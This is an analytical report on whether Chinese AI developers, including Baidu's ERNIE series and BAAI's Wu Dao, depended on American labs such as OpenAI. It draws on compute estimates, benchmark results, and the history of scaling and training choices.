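# Chinese AI Firms at the Frontier: Fast Followers or Independent Innovators?

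## The question, the firms and the terms

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. American companies have built the most capable ones, and Chinese developers have followed closely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, based on data to December 2025. The American companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders cited the safety of advanced AI as a reason for starting them.

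Did Chinese progress depend on OpenAI and Anthropic showing what was possible, or would a US frontier led by Google and Meta have had the same effect? The answer bears on whether founding such labs was wise. A lab that builds advanced AI to make it safer also shows everyone else that such systems are possible. If this led Chinese firms to enter the field, the extra competition counts against having founded the lab, though only slightly if Google would have shown the same thing a few months later.

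### Four Chinese developers

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and has developed the ERNIE family of language models since 2019. It long kept its models closed, but according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), it has since let anyone download some of its flagship models.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-sponsored institute that has supported Chinese AI projects with funding and computing power, as Ben Cottier notes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. It presented its own series of large models, Wu Dao, in 2021.

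Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Many developers around the world use its Qwen models, which it was developing long before DeepSeek became famous.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The chip maker Nvidia then lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history.

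### How developers make and compare language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Before training, these numbers are random and the predictions are useless.

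In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6. This stage takes weeks or months and most of the computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers.

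Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule approximates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter per token. The rule ignores attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens against each other, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total computation.

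GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 because they use a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

A mixture of experts is a network divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token. For these models, N in the rule counts only the parameters that run, as *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does in its estimates. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. If it trained on the 36 trillion tokens that *UberWeb* lists for the smaller Qwen3 models, the rule gives about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Counting all 235 billion parameters would make the figure more than ten times as large.

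A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download the trained parameters. Other people can then run and adapt the model, though they may not know how to make a similar one.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores can mislead because the test questions may already be in the training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's data, but they missed some because of a software bug and found it too expensive to retrain the model.

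### What a follower can take from a leader

"Copying" covers at least five things, and they differ a good deal in what the follower needs from the leader.

| What the follower takes | What it consists of | How the follower gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The knowledge that a capability is achievable | News of the result is enough |
| Recipe | The architecture, data preparation and training procedure from which others can rebuild the model | Papers and code, if the leader publishes them |
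| Weights | The trained parameters themselves | A download, if the leader offers one |
| Outputs | Text written by the leader's model, for use as training material | Access to the running model, or text that its users have passed on |
| Goal | A view of what is worth building, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work | Public statements, interviews, company charters |

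A firm can take the proof and the goal without any contact with the leader. It can also read the recipe without contact if the leader has published it. Getting the weights requires a release or a theft, and getting the outputs requires someone to have access to the running model. A leader that stops publishing and blocks foreign users can therefore hold back much of its recipe, weights and outputs. To hold back the proof, it would have to hide that the model exists, which is hard to do while selling it.

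The best evidence on how much simply knowing that a model can be built helps other labs comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Cottier wrote in 2022 on GPT-3 and eight similar models. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up the development of comparable models, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. Google and DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google owns, already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seemed to lack the insight that such models were useful and that the gains from scale were predictable. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both labs' work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, and he says he is very uncertain how much the publicity affected any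 particular lab.

The demonstration effect is this change in others' beliefs and spending, apart from any technical detail disclosed. It should be strongest among firms that have the money and skill to build a similar system but aren't convinced it would work. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) similarly distinguishes between attention to an idea, which helps people who had not thought of it, and detailed information or finished software, which helps people who lack the skill to act on it. Proof alone does little for a poorer or less experienced developer. Even Meta's well-funded AI lab did not publish OPT-175B, the first successful attempt at an explicit replication of GPT-3, until May 2022, two years after GPT-3 appeared.

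Rethink Priorities found that neither data nor algorithmic ideas held developers back much, since data was cheap compared with computing power and most of the ideas became public. *Publication decisions for large language models*, part of the same project, found that researchers at leading labs had a strong incentive to publish their architectures and training details. When the leading lab withheld something, others sometimes released a substitute. For example, OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a code library that did much the same job, and Meta used it for OPT-175B.

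Following was also cheap. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Part of that saving came from Meta's use of a newer generation of Nvidia chips, up to six times as efficient, which any firm would have had after waiting two years, even without OpenAI's disclosures.

A follower saves the most work by using the weights and outputs of other developers' models. Stanford HAI reports that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have passed on advanced skills this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a teacher that already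 exists, so a developer that relied on it alone would always trail another.

The goal is the hardest of the five to trace. A company can accept that GPT-3 works and still see it as a better component for a search engine. It takes a further step to decide that the same line of work leads to AGI and to spend accordingly, and a firm could take that idea from OpenAI, DeepMind, or decades of earlier writing about machine intelligence.

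### Safety-motivated labs and the two baselines

In this report, a safety-motivated lab is a developer founded with the safety of advanced AI as a stated aim, whether or not it has lived up to that aim. OpenAI, which started in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021, qualify, but Google and Meta do not.

DeepMind is a disputed case. It was founded in London in 2010 to build AGI, and it has employed safety researchers for years. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had spoken publicly about AGI's dangers before Google bought the company in 2014. Its early work on large language models also had a safety motive. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the people behind Gopher, DeepMind's first very large language model, had begun scaling up soon after he arrived. They wanted such models for research on alignment,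 the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Irving added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

The counterfactual therefore comes in two versions. The first removes OpenAI and Anthropic but keeps Meta and all of Google, including DeepMind. The stricter version also removes DeepMind, leaving only Meta and Google's own research groups. Google would still have the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which its researchers published in 2017, but it would lose DeepMind's Gopher. Rethink Priorities identifies Gopher as the first model better than GPT-3. It was finished in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

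Gopher also shows why the announcement date is the one that counts. DeepMind held the paper back for about nine months, by Cottier's estimate, and published it in December 2021. A Chinese lab could have learned nothing from it before then. The stricter baseline is harder to apply after April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its main in-house AI group. The Gemini models come from the combined organisation, and nobody can say precisely what Google would have built without DeepMind.

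### Why "follower" is a matter of degree

A fast follower reproduces a capability soon after another developer has shown that it is possible. An independent innovator produces methods or capabilities without needing a rival to demonstrate them first. Hardly any developer is purely one or the other. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI followed Google by using a variant of Google's transformer architecture, and Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward scaling up of OpenAI's previous model. But OpenAI was ahead of every other developer in scale and in the capabilities that scale produced.

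Rethink Priorities distinguishes replication, training a model of identical design to nearly identical performance, from incremental research, making a relatively small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better result. Until May 2022, incremental research was the main route to a model of GPT-3's class, and it produced nine such models, including Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Cottier saw little sign of developers reaching the same idea independently. Most of these teams were therefore neither copying nor starting afresh, so it makes more sense to assess each component (architecture, data, training software, the decision to spend) than to label the whole firm. It also helps to ask how long the firm would have taken without others' work, because saving three months has very different consequences from saving three years.

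Following the American frontier does not by itself show that a Chinese firm depends on a safety-motivated lab. Brown and colleagues list six models that mark the growth of language models before GPT-3, from 100 million parameters to 17 billion. OpenAI built two of them. The other four, which included the three largest, came from Google (two), Nvidia and Microsoft. The industry was already scaling up, and OpenAI's particular contribution was a jump to ten times the size of any comparable model. A Chinese lab drew on Google's work if it adopted the transformer, and on Meta's if it built on Llama.

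But this kind of borrowing can hide earlier borrowing. Meta made OPT-175B to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, and Nvidia based the first version of Megatron heavily on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A Chinese firm that took nothing directly from OpenAI may still have used tools that would have looked different, or arrived later, without OpenAI's work.

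## Baidu's ERNIE, which began from Google's BERT

### A scaling law from Baidu's Silicon Valley lab

Baidu's work on scaling predates OpenAI's first GPT model, which came out in June 2018. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab measured how a neural network's error falls as its training data grows. They tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

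For each task they shuffled a large dataset and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. On each subset they trained networks of different sizes and kept the one that did best on examples it had not seen. The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks. In all four tasks the error followed a power law:

error ≈ α × m^β

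Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls as the data grows. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, and for speech recognition about −0.30. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 4% for the word models and 19% for speech. Halving the error takes ten times as much data for speech, but about 39,000 times as much for the word models. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

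This meant a developer could estimate in advance how much a model would improve with more data and computing power. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI later used the same kind of regularity to predict GPT-4's final loss, by fitting a power law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

Because the team worked in California, its result is weak evidence of what researchers in China could do at the time. It is more useful for judging whether Baidu needed OpenAI, since a Chinese company funded the work and published it more than two years before OpenAI's scaling paper. Some of the influence also ran from Baidu to American labs. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier power law from Baidu's Deep Speech 2 paper on speech recognition, whose first-listed author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

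But Baidu did not follow the study with a giant language model. Its first ERNIE models, in 2019, were the same size as Google's BERT. GPT-3's later success evidently changed Baidu's plans more than the study's curve had.

### How ERNIE changed BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model from which ERNIE started. The training program hides random words in a sentence, and BERT learns to predict them from the words on both sides. It also learns to judge whether two sentences are adjacent in a text. A developer can then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

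Using the words on both sides of a gap helps a model interpret existing text, but it is poorly suited to writing, where the model has only the words so far. OpenAI's GPT models avoid this problem because they predict the next word. Google's contribution was still partly connected to OpenAI's, since Devlin and colleagues present BERT's two-sided reading as a departure from earlier models, including the first GPT.

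Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, kept BERT's basic design and the size of its smaller version, and changed what the training program hides. Their example is the sentence "Harry Potter is a series of fantasy novels written by J. K. Rowling." If the program hides only "Harry", the model can guess it from "Potter" and learns nothing about who wrote the books. ERNIE's training therefore added two stages in which whole phrases or whole names disappear:

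| Training stage | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Single words | ___ Potter is a series ___ fantasy novels ___ by British author J. ___ Rowling |
| Whole phrases | Harry Potter is ___ ___ ___ fantasy novels ___ by British author ___ ___ ___ |
| Whole names | Harry Potter is a series ___ fantasy novels ___ by British author ___ ___ ___ |

The change makes particular sense in Chinese, where the basic unit is a single character. Many words and names have several characters, so a model can often guess a hidden one from the others.

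ERNIE beat BERT on all five Chinese tasks that Sun and colleagues tried, by 0.4 to 1.9 points on the main test sets. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.4%. The new masking was only part of the reason. When the team trained on a tenth of its data, hiding phrases and names raised XNLI accuracy by 0.8 points, from 76.8% to 77.6%. Training on all the data added another 0.8 points, bringing it to 78.4%.

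Of the 173 million sentences in that data, 152 million came from Baidu's online encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum, and the rest came from Chinese Wikipedia.

*Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (2020), a paper from outside Baidu, describes ERNIE as a way to optimise BERT's masking and likens its phrase masking to hiding several consecutive words at once. Researchers often credit the latter technique to BERT's creators because of the name of a model that team entered on a public leaderboard. ERNIE was a useful improvement to Google's method, made within six months of BERT's publication.

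For the second version, described in *ERNIE 2.0*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained one model on seven tasks, adding new tasks over time while continuing to train on the old ones so that the model would not forget them. One task was to put shuffled parts of a paragraph back in order. Another used Baidu's search logs. Given a query and the title of a web page, the model had to predict whether users had clicked on the page, whether they had seen it without clicking, or whether it was irrelevant. These query-and-title pairs made up 30% of the Chinese training text, and few other companies could have supplied them.

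ERNIE 2.0 again used BERT's network sizes. Its larger version beat BERT's on the English tests, for example scoring 88.7% to BERT's 86.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. XLNet, a 2019 model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, was a closer rival. ERNIE 2.0 scored higher than XLNet on several English tests and slightly lower on one, with 89.1% to XLNet's 89.8%. Baidu was competing with Google on the same tests and with models of similar size, a few hundred million parameters.

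### What GPT-3 changed

Before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, Baidu already had a language-model programme and had built ERNIE-GEN, a text-generating variant of ERNIE. The clearest change after GPT-3 was in size. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described a model with 10 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the larger version of ERNIE 2.0.

The ERNIE 3.0 paper cites GPT-3 and T5, a 2019 Google model with 11 billion parameters, as examples of the benefits of scale. ERNIE 3.0 was about the size of T5, so Google's example could have been enough to prompt Baidu to scale up.

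Sun and colleagues also explain why they departed from GPT-3's design. GPT-3 was trained on plain text, with no explicit store of facts, and models that only predict the next word did relatively poorly when fine-tuned for language understanding. ERNIE 3.0 therefore had a large shared network feeding two small ones, one that processed text in both directions and one that generated it from left to right. It was also trained on a Baidu database of more than 50 million facts. In one exercise, the model was given a fact alongside an encyclopedia sentence that expressed it, and had to fill in a missing part of either.

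The criticism of GPT-3 was reasonable by the measures of the time. In July 2021 an English version of ERNIE 3.0 took first place on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with 90.6 points. The previous best, a T5-based system, had 90.4, and people scored 89.8. GPT-3 had scored only 71.8, but without fine-tuning and with just 32 examples per task. SuperGLUE rankings favored the kind of model Baidu already knew how to build and barely reflected GPT-3's ability to take on new tasks without retraining.

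GPT-3's influence is clearer in the next model. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) opens by citing GPT-3 alone as evidence that scaling up works, and describes a model with 260 billion parameters, about one and a half times as many as GPT-3. Such citations show how researchers justified the work to other researchers, but Baidu's managers may have had different reasons for funding it. Rivalry within China could also have played a part, since the paper stresses that Titan was the largest Chinese model of its type.

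Titan kept ERNIE 3.0's structure and added ways to control its writing. Users could specify a genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length, and the model could rank its own drafts by how much they resembled real text. The extra size helped little on fine-tuned tasks, where many scores rose by less than a point. It helped much more on some tasks that the model attempted without further training, the kind of gain OpenAI had reported for GPT-3. On one test of filling gaps in Chinese passages, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 74.6%.

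### How much compute the two large models used

The best-known survey of these models, Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, gives unreliable compute figures for both. Its table lists 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP for ERNIE 3.0. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on 375 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 10 billion × 375 billion ≈ 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP

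The corrected total is more than 9,000 times the listed figure of 2.4 × 10^18 operations, and about one-fourteenth of GPT-3's total. Baidu used 384 Nvidia V100 chips, which at full speed could have done the listed number of operations in under a minute.

Ding and Xiao's table lists Titan's training compute as 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but their text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger number appears to be a misreading. In the Titan paper, Sun and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to train a huge model by calculating that GPT-3 would take 28 days to train on 2,048 V100s. Ding and Xiao attribute that calculation to Titan and count Titan among the Chinese models that matched GPT-3's compute.

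The smaller number implies that Titan had seen about 27 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. This is plausible, because Titan was still in training when Baidu published its results. Training it on as many tokens as GPT-3 would have taken about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Titan was larger than GPT-3, but its size is no evidence that Baidu had used as much compute to train it.

Baidu trained Titan partly on Chinese hardware. It used its own Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910 processors at Peng Cheng Lab, a government-sponsored institute in Shenzhen. Baidu's own engineers adapted the company's deep-learning software, PaddlePaddle, to divide the work differently on each type of chip. On the Huawei cluster, dividing the network better roughly doubled the training speed with 22% more processors.

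### From ERNIE Bot to ERNIE 5.0

Baidu launched ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented it as the first major technology company to offer a Chinese alternative, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023). At first only business partners and people from a waiting list could use ERNIE Bot, and the list grew to more than 1.2 million. Early testers found it similar to ChatGPT, with errors even in simple algebra.

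Baidu had a conversational model before ChatGPT was released. Ding and Xiao list PLATO-XL, a Baidu dialogue model with 11 billion parameters, under September 2021, and ERNIE Bot's models drew on both the ERNIE and PLATO series. ChatGPT showed how many people wanted such a product, and that demand is a likelier explanation for the timing of ERNIE Bot's launch than Baidu getting the idea from ChatGPT.

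As late as August 2024, *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) described ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen as the two main commercial language models in China. The version of ERNIE it tested was closed, although Baidu had released the code and trained models for both early versions in 2019.

In June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu reversed course again and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. The timing suggests that DeepSeek's success influenced the decision, but Baidu was already under pressure from Alibaba, which had been releasing Qwen weights since 2023. The pressure to release weights did not come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which kept their best models closed.

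Baidu has continued the programme into 2026. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among its contributors at least five of the ten people who wrote the original ERNIE paper. Baidu therefore still has its own flagship series and some of the people who started it, but Qwen and DeepSeek have attracted far more attention abroad.

### Why the early start did not give Baidu the lead

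Baidu's head start was largely in models that interpret text, which its researchers were improving in 2019. What they learned about hiding names and phrases during training was of limited use once the field moved to models that predict the next word. Hestness and colleagues had found that better model designs reduce error but do not make it fall faster as training data grows. Baidu's masking method was an improvement of this sort, and a competitor could make up for it with more data and a larger network.

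Any Chinese company could also read the BERT paper and the changes Baidu had published. By 2021 Baidu had little or no lead in scale over other Chinese companies. Ding and Xiao estimate that PLUG, an Alibaba model from April 2021, used 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP of compute, more than ERNIE 3.0. Huawei and the server maker Inspur both announced models with more than 200 billion parameters before Titan appeared.

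Sun and colleagues described ERNIE 3.0's four-terabyte collection as the largest Chinese training corpus, ahead of BAAI's, which had 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text, and Huawei's, which had 1.1 terabytes. But Rethink Priorities found that a lack of data rarely held developers back, so having more text was probably a small advantage for Baidu.

Baidu may have lost support from outside developers by keeping ERNIE closed, since they could adapt Qwen freely. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with closed models. With a closed model, Baidu had to win customers on quality or price, and ERNIE had no lasting advantage in either.

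## BAAI's Wu Dao and the Chinese response to GPT-3

Baidu was already building language models when OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had public money and leading researchers but no large language model, so its Wu Dao project is better evidence of GPT-3's effect in China than Baidu's work is.

### State backing before GPT-3

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

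The common claim that AlphaGo triggered the plan rests largely on timing. Officials could hardly have drafted a national plan in the two months after the Wuzhen match, so the 2016 match is the better candidate. But the government had already included AI in its Internet Plus policy in July 2015, before either match. If AlphaGo did sway Chinese officials, the influence came from DeepMind, which Google already owned and whose status as a safety-motivated lab is disputed.

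State-backed labs soon followed. Ding and Xiao single out Zhejiang Lab (September 2017), Peng Cheng Lab (March 2018) and BAAI (November 2018). The Chinese government had usually supported research through grants from a national science foundation. These labs instead brought researchers and money together in one place and often funded or built the models themselves.

BAAI is a nonprofit sponsored by the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's Party committee and city government. It draws on scholars from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leaders from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao write that it appears to be China's most ambitious initiative explicitly aimed at AGI.

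In March 2021, well before ChatGPT, the AI news site Synced reported that BAAI wanted Wu Dao to help it explore "universal intelligence". It is less clear that BAAI's founders had this aim in 2018. *Large Language Models for Chinese*, a newsletter article from 2021, describes BAAI's original purpose as helping the government make China the global centre of AI, a goal that does not require AGI.

### From CPM to Wu Dao 2.0

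Work on Wu Dao began in about October 2020, five months after GPT-3. The first result came that December, when Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *CPM*, presented a Chinese language model from Tsinghua and BAAI. It had 2.6 billion parameters and took two weeks to train on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. The training settings imply about 63 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 2.6 billion × 63 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP

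CPM used about 1/320 of GPT-3's training compute, but it was large enough to test few-shot learning, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. In few-shot learning, a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model does the task without any change to its parameters. In the zero-shot version, the user gives no examples.

Zhang and colleagues found some of the same effect in Chinese. In one test, the model had to choose which of ten idioms was missing from a passage. With no training on the task, the largest version of CPM was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a version with 109 million parameters. CPM was much worse at answering questions about a text. On one reading test, it gave exactly the right answer 1.3% of the time with no example and 3.7% with one.

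BAAI then made CPM part of Wu Dao 1.0, a set of four projects:

| Project | What it did | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan | Chinese language model, based on CPM | 2.6 billion parameters |
| Wen Lan | Matched images with text | 1 billion |
| Wen Hui | Generated text, using a new design called GLM | 11.3 billion |
| Wen Su | Predicted the structure of proteins and other biomolecules, using Google's BERT | Not given |

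Sources disagree about when Wu Dao 1.0 came out. Some give January 2021, but Synced covered the launch in March, and Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* also gives March. Researchers on the project had already spoken to Wired in January, so the January date may refer to the first publicity rather than the formal launch.

Synced also reported that Wen Yuan performed about as well as GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks. GPT-3 was a weak baseline for Chinese, since 93% of the words in its training text were English.

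Wen Hui's GLM was the most original of the four. It was trained to fill in a hidden stretch of text one token at a time, using the remaining text on both sides. This combines BERT's use of context from both directions with GPT's token-by-token generation.

BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021 and said it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of models, although news coverage described it as a single model that could do anything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. The family included CPM-2, an updated Wen Lan, a 4-billion-parameter image generator called CogView, and M6, a model for images and text from Alibaba and Tsinghua.

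Tsinghua University says the 1.75-trillion-parameter model belongs to the Wen Hui branch. No paper describes how the team trained the model or how it performed, so outsiders have little basis for judging it.

The method for reaching that size came from Google. A mixture of experts lets a developer add parameters without adding much computation, and Google's Switch Transformer had reached 1.6 trillion parameters this way in January 2021. The Wu Dao team wrote its own software, FastMoE, to train such models with PyTorch, the deep-learning software from Facebook (now Meta). Wu Dao 2.0 was therefore built more like Google's model than OpenAI's, although BAAI promoted it by comparing it with OpenAI's.

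### Why parameter counts mislead

Ding and Xiao's study is the fullest account of these models in English. They selected 26 models released between 2020 and 2022, using parameter count and training compute to judge significance. They read the papers and announcements, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs, followed discussions on Chinese social media and applied to use the models themselves. The sample starts with CPM, so it doesn't cover what Chinese labs were doing before GPT-3. Some of the study's compute figures are also wrong, including some for Baidu's models.

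The table below compares six of the models with GPT-3. The figures for PLUG and M6-10T are Ding and Xiao's estimates, and the others come from the usual rule.

| Model | Developers | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 100% |
| CPM | Tsinghua, BAAI | Dec 2020 | 2.6 billion | 1.0 × 10^21 | 0.3% |
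| PLUG | Alibaba | Apr 2021 | 27 billion | 3.6 × 10^22 | 11% |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab and others | Apr 2021 | 207 billion | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 (disputed) | 16% to 160% |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | Oct 2021 | 10 trillion (mixture of experts) | 5.5 × 10^21 | 2% |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Oct 2021 | 245 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 85% |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, BAAI, Zhipu | Aug 2022 | 130 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 99% |

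The clearest case is Alibaba's M6-10T, which had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but, by Ding and Xiao's estimate, used one 57th of the training compute. Even if its 512 V100 chips had run at full theoretical speed for all ten days of training, they would have done less than a fifth of GPT-3's computation. Alibaba also saved work by having the layers share one set of parameters at first, so the model had ten trillion distinct parameters only after the layers were separated later in training.

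The largest models may not have had GPT-3's main ability. Wu, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Yuan 1.0* (October 2021) that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied a mixture-of-experts model to few-shot or zero-shot learning. Developers were still retraining these models for each task.

PanGu-α is the most frequently cited example. Ding and Xiao report that its developers stopped training it after 40 billion tokens and 796 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, compared with 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days for GPT-3. (One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.) By these figures, PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but was trained with less than a quarter of the compute.

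The 796 figure appears in the Yuan 1.0 paper. Wu and colleagues multiplied parameters by tokens and then by 8, instead of the usual 6, because the chips repeated some calculations to avoid storing the results. This repetition takes time but doesn't improve the model. With a factor of 6, PanGu-α's total falls to about 600, or a sixth of GPT-3's.

However, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) points to a much longer run. It lists 260,000 training steps, half on 2,048 sequences and half on 1,024, with 1,024 tokens in each sequence, for a total of about 409 billion tokens. Another table in the paper shows how many times the model went through each source of text, which implies about 318 billion. Either number would put PanGu-α's compute above GPT-3's. The team said the model was "still under-trained" because its loss was still falling, but that could be true after either a short or a long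 run. Until someone explains the discrepancy, PanGu-α is a poor example of a large model with little training.

Wu and colleagues put the training compute of Yuan 1.0, a model from the server maker Inspur, at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, and Ding and Xiao count the model among those that matched or surpassed GPT-3. But the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token gives about 3,070, somewhat below GPT-3's compute. Wu and colleagues also report a lower final loss than GPT-3's, 1.64 against 1.73, but the two numbers aren't comparable because loss per token depends on the language and on how the vocabulary divides it.

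Ding and Xiao's estimate of the compute used to train GLM-130B is too low. They list 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, based on 96 Nvidia A100 chips running for two months. According to Tsinghua University's project page, *GLM-130B*, the model had trained on more than 400 billion tokens by 3 July 2022, which takes about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Running at full speed, 96 A100s could have done only half of that in two months. Ding and Xiao probably counted eight-chip servers as single chips.

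If the shorter figure for PanGu-α's training run is correct, GLM-130B was the first of these models to reach GPT-3's training compute, 26 months after GPT-3. Meta took nearly as long, releasing OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, only two months before GLM-130B.

GLM-130B's developers also reported slightly better results than GPT-3 on some English tests. The model led by 5 points on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, and by 0.9 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The MMLU result, effectively a tie, is the better guide because GLM-130B was trained to fill gaps in text, which helps on LAMBADA. On Chinese tests, GLM-130B scored far above Baidu's larger ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

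### The chips behind the models

Most of this work ran on American hardware. Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips. One was PanGu-α, which used Huawei's Ascend 910 processors and MindSpore software. Another was BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters, which ran on a Chinese supercomputer with rather dated 14-nanometre processors.

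Ding and Xiao argue that a shortage of compute limited some models. Alibaba planned to train PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but cut the run to 35 days. Zeng and colleagues moved half of PanGu-α's 2,048 chips to other experiments partway through training. The United States did not restrict A100 sales to China until late August 2022, so the shortage in 2021 more likely reflected budgets and priorities than export controls.

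### What GPT-3 changed

The developers cited GPT-3 as a reason for their work. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with GPT-3 and explain that Chinese researchers could not easily use it because its training text was mostly English and OpenAI had not released the parameters. Zeng and colleagues call it "revolutionary" for practical uses because it removed the need to label many examples and retrain a model for every new task. As with Baidu's papers, such statements are fairly weak evidence on their own.

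The timing is better evidence. Google's T5 reached 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020. In December 2020, Zhang and colleagues believed that CPM, with 2.6 billion parameters, was the largest Chinese language model. So in the 14 months after T5, Chinese labs had apparently published nothing even a quarter of T5's size. Eleven months after GPT-3, Huawei and its partners had a 207-billion-parameter model.

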